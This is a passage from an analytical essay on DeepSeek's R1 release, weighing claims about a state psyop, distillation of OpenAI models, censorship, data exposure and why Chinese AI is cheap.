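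Some of the surprise was justified, even among experts. ChinaTalk wrote that people in China's AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter, told Fortune (2025) that "a lot of us, including myself, got this wrong", referring to China's ability to make frontier breakthroughs.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on 26 January, after the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. President Trump called the release "a wake-up call for our industries". The Sputnik comparison captures the American shock quite well, but it fits the event badly. The Soviet Union reached orbit before the US, through a secret state programme. DeepSeek was a private company that matched an American model a few months after that model came out, and it published R1's weights and a description of its methods.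 This time the American spending programme also came before the panic, since Trump had announced Stargate on 21 January.

Another criticism is that the coverage focused too much on DeepSeek's nationality. Culpium's *Deepseek is More Wall Street Than Silicon Valley* calls the US–China rivalry framing "kind of lazy" and considers the company's origin in a quant fund much more important. That goes a little far, since the export controls and China's supply of engineers both mattered. But the hedge fund, unlike nationality alone, explains where the company's money and chips came from.

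### Was the release a state operation?

On 28 January, *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model* (Lim, 2025) reported that analysts were calling a run of Chinese releases "coordinated psyops" (psychological operations) to counter Stargate. Only one of the two analysts in the article, Ray Wang of Constellation Research, uses the word, though the headline gives the impression that the view was common. Wang says "This is obviously a psyops" and dismisses DeepSeek's work as "reverse engineering for efficiency". The other, Deepika Giri of the market research firm IDC, says only that China needed to reinforce its position in the industry and that the reason for the timing was hard to know.

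The dates don't support Wang's claim that the Chinese releases were meant to counter the Stargate announcement. Lim lists new models from MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent alongside DeepSeek's. But MiniMax released its models in mid-January, and DeepSeek released V3 in December and R1 on 20 January, all before the announcement. A more ordinary explanation is the Lunar New Year on 29 January. Chinese companies close for at least a week then, so they have good reason to ship their work beforehand.

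R1 did come out on the day of Trump's inauguration, a date everyone knew in advance. Liang attended a government briefing with Premier Li Qiang the same day, according to The China Week, so senior officials were paying attention to DeepSeek before most Americans had heard of it. In February he had a seat at a meeting with President Xi Jinping. This attention doesn't show that the government controlled DeepSeek, and there is no public evidence that it chose the release date. High-Flyer was still the company's only backer, and the state AI fund's investment in the June 2026 round would buy only about 0.3% of it.

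### Distillation

The claim that DeepSeek had copied American models is harder to dismiss. Shortly after the selloff, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its models, a practice called distillation. OpenAI's terms forbid using distillation to build competing models. *How DeepSeek Is Redefining the Future of AI* (Liu, Qu and Jia, February 2025) covered such claims, along with experts who rejected them.

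DeepSeek has conceded part of this. Its researchers wrote in Nature that the web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the model may have learned from them indirectly. They said this was not deliberate.

Copying is a poor explanation for R1's ability to reason. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from its users, so DeepSeek could not simply have trained on it, and R1-Zero improved through reinforcement learning. Distillation could still have made the base model better or supplied examples for other stages of training, but outsiders can't measure how much it contributed.

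*DeepSeek distilling Open AI?* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the accusation that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models was in the news again in February 2026. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

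Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US in July. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai goes further, describing the American measures as a new round of technology controls driven by unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models.

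The Chinese officials have a point, since developers everywhere use distillation, often on their own models. But a standard method can still break a supplier's terms, and American unease doesn't make the accusation false. The bigger disagreement is about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) attributes China's lower training costs to distillation and more efficient designs. This mixed explanation seems the most likely for DeepSeek, because the company has published much of the engineering behind its savings.

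### Censorship and user data

Two of the concerns raised in January 2025 were well founded. Sheehan expected American officials to worry that data from DeepSeek's app would go to China, where the Communist Party could access it. Basic security was also a concern, because within days of the selloff the security firm Wiz reported finding a DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories exposed on the internet.

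Open weights solve part of the privacy problem, because a company that runs R1 on its own servers sends nothing to DeepSeek. Chatham House counts this among the attractions of Chinese models. But a downloaded model can still avoid or slant political subjects, because Chinese rules require public AI services to respect "core socialist values" and developers comply partly through training. Users can retrain the model to reduce this censorship, but most won't. ChinaFile's title suggests that censorship has not put off many users abroad. This makes the censorship more important, since more people are getting answers from these models.

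### Ma on why Chinese AI is cheap

Ma disagreed most clearly with the alarmed view of Chinese AI in October 2026, on Leong's podcast. The denial of an export plan comes from Leong's summary, and her own words make somewhat different points. She mentioned China's price-sensitive customers and said that the government is "not looking to build a multi-trillion dollar AI behemoth". According to Ma, officials want the best technology to survive, to spread widely on a self-sufficient Chinese base, and to keep getting cheaper.

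There is good evidence for the competition. Jiang (2026), in *AI for less*, describes a deepening price war in June, with companies offering discounts to win market share and analysts expecting further cuts. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, also stresses how brutal the domestic market is. AI Proem's *How to understand China's LLMs as a business* reports a consensus among product managers and investors that China is too competitive, with ByteDance and Alibaba giving away office software. This source is not independent of Ma, because AI Proem and her firm do research together.

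DeepSeek helped start the price war when it cut its prices in May 2024, long before it had many foreign users. In a July 2024 remark reproduced in Tech Buzz China's *LIANG Wenfeng (梁文锋)* (2026), Liang said the company had become a "catfish", an outsider that stirs up a sleepy market, by accident. Competition also seems to have led more companies to release their models' weights. Stanford HAI notes that Baidu, which had kept its models closed, has since opened some of its flagships.

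Other analysts see a deliberate national strategy. Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that Beijing is prioritising AI that is cheap, open-weight and exportable, and points to its central control over where data centres go. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which low prices and open models bring wide adoption, which improves the models and leads to further adoption. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026.

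Luong's loop could operate without anyone in Beijing having planned it, so the variants alone don't count against Ma, but Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 does. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) reports that Xi said China would promote its open-source models abroad and train thousands of AI practitioners in developing countries. China had something like an export plan, then, three months before Ma's interview. But Tan also reports that regulators were discussing whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced models, so the government had not settled on exporting everything.

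State support also lowers costs at home. *Why China’s Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*, a Bloomberg explainer, reports that regional governments fund open-weight models. In her August 2025 thread on X, Ma herself credited government investment with making China's electricity "secure and inexpensive", and according to Leong's summary, she describes city governments as service providers for startups. She seems to accept that the state makes AI cheaper and to doubt only that its aim is to sell AI abroad.

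Her argument convincingly explains how prices first fell, since the price war began in 2024 among companies fighting over Chinese customers, two years before Xi's plan. It describes 2026 less well, because by then the government was openly promoting the results overseas. It also leaves out a motive particular to DeepSeek. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) reports on a leaked transcript in which Liang puts the long-term goal of artificial general intelligence ahead of short-term gains. A founder with those priorities can charge very little even when no competitor forces him to.
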